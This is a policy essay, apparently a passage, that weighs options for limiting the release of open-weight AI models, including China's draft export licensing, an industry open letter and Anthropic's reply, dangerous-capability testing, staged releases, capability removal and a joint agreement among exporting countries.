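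The ability to halt exports gives a country leverage, but imposing a halt can waste that leverage. Foreign users have something to lose while the models keep coming. Once the models stop, those users start looking for replacements, and after nine months they may have found one. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* interprets the draft in terms of leverage. The draft requires a licence for weights, which make foreign users independent, but not for APIs, which keep them dependent on a Chinese provider. The article also notes that some of the listed technologies, such as methods for dividing work between different makers' chips, carry no misuse risk.

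The ministry's stated reason is security, and the entries on malicious code support it. The wider list suggests that officials also had commercial aims. Their licensing decisions would be better evidence of motive than the stated reason or the list, because a government concerned with misuse would refuse to release a model with dangerous skills to anyone, while one seeking leverage would approve it for countries that cooperated.

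### Where companies stand

On 24 July 2026, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Mistral published an open letter in response to reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open models, partly because of alleged distillation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter with more than 200 signatories. Press reports of 70 or 150 probably reflect earlier versions.

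The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and because outsiders can find flaws in open models. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to treat distillation as a normal technique, with targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying, but none of them promises to publish a frontier model.

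The signatories' interests vary. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks signed, which lends some support to the claim about defenders. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia gains when many small developers need chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that companies are blocking security measures that would cost them revenue. OpenAI's position is mixed. The editorial notes that the company has accused DeepSeek of the kind of distillation the letter defends, and Stout reports that its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, argued about a week before the letter that open models discourage investment at the frontier.

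Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and regarded those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not affect criminals. Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control but disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology it expects wide access to favour attackers, who might build a virus faster than anyone could produce a vaccine.

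These measures would benefit Anthropic commercially, since chip limits and curbs on distillation weaken its Chinese competitors. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that Anthropic's statement does not say plainly what should happen to those models.

### Limits above a tested level of danger

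Several proposals would restrict a model only if tests found it dangerous. Just Security's article on export controls proposes that developers assess each model's risks under independent oversight and release the most dangerous models only to vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar scale, which would let developers release models more openly as they demonstrate safety. Most users would lose nothing, so these proposals would avoid much of the harm of a general halt.

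Testing before release addresses the claim that nobody can recall published weights, because the developer still holds the only copies when deciding whether to publish. It does not address the claims about replication and the number of developers, since a foreign laboratory could train an equally dangerous model and publish it untested. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would extend the tests to foreign developers by making them a condition of selling in the United States. That might influence a company with American customers, but it would have less effect on one that gives its weights away.

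MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would ban models that fail the review. He rejects the objection that only criminals would then have them, arguing that countries ban guns to good effect and that American law can reach the platforms and cloud companies through which people obtain and run models. His reply is stronger for the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines, than for small ones, which users have repeatedly copied and re-uploaded after a withdrawal.

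The tests are another weak point. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that officials still lack reliable measures of dangerous capabilities, and that a model that passes a badly set threshold will spread worldwide. Testers would also have to remove the model's safeguards first, as an attacker would. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus and got an answer, though this doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

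As models improve, a fixed limit would eventually cover the entire frontier, turning the targeted policy into a general halt. Officials could avoid this by raising the limit once defenders had dealt with a particular threat, which is how Toner's buffer is supposed to work. But they could not also guarantee that every open release would remain legal. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot both make that guarantee and address catastrophic risks.

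### Later releases and narrower ones

A developer can offer a model through an API first and publish the weights months later. Meanwhile, it can watch how people misuse the model and warn those who need to prepare. The Manhattan Institute's scheme would make later releases predictable, so users could plan around them. Moonshot waited 11 days after launch to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro, which is too short for most defensive work.

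Staged release partly answers the first sceptical claim, because it postpones publishing the weights, which can't be undone. It doesn't prevent replication, and may help it a little, because competitors can train on the hosted model's answers while they wait. The useful delay also ends once any developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. If Moonshot waited six months and Meta published an equal model after two, the useful delay would be two months.

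A narrower approach is to remove a specific ability before release, as Moonshot did when it filtered hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Anthropic points to research with the company AE Studio on modular training, which aims to keep risky knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can leave out. If the removal lasts, the first sceptical claim matters less, because the weights that spread lack the dangerous skill. However, attackers may be able to restore the skill with further training. Defenders also lose some of it, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

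The other two claims still stand, because another laboratory can train the missing ability into its own model. But removing the ability gives that laboratory less reason to do so than a halt would. A halt leaves all foreign users of open models without new ones, which creates a market for a competitor, whereas a model that lacks only some hacking skills still satisfies most of those users.

### An agreement among exporting countries

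Only a joint limit directly reduces the number of independent developers who could release a replacement. In the earlier example, Meta, Thinking Machines and Mistral would each take 24 months on average to replace a withheld Chinese model, so foreigners would wait an average of eight months for the first replacement. If the United States joined the halt, only Mistral would remain and the average wait would rise to 24 months. If France joined too, the wait would last until a developer in another country caught up.

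The agreement would weaken as training became cheaper, because developers in more countries could afford to train a comparable model. Weights published before the agreement would stay public. Members could see a breach at once, because publishing a model is a public act, but they could not undo it.

MacCarthy thinks that China and the United States could cooperate on AI if the common interest were clear, narrow and technical. He cites their joint police work against child-abuse networks and online scam centres as precedents. In those cases neither government had to restrain companies it values. A joint limit on open weights would burden China more than the United States, because most developers releasing open models near the frontier are Chinese. China would presumably want something in return. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market depend on safety tests for all models,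 which would give Washington something to bargain with.

Anthropic also believes that testing would work only if China took part, and sees biological weapons as a possible starting point because a pandemic would threaten both countries. China would also give up less under an agreement limited to biological weapons, since its laboratories could keep publishing models for programming and office work.
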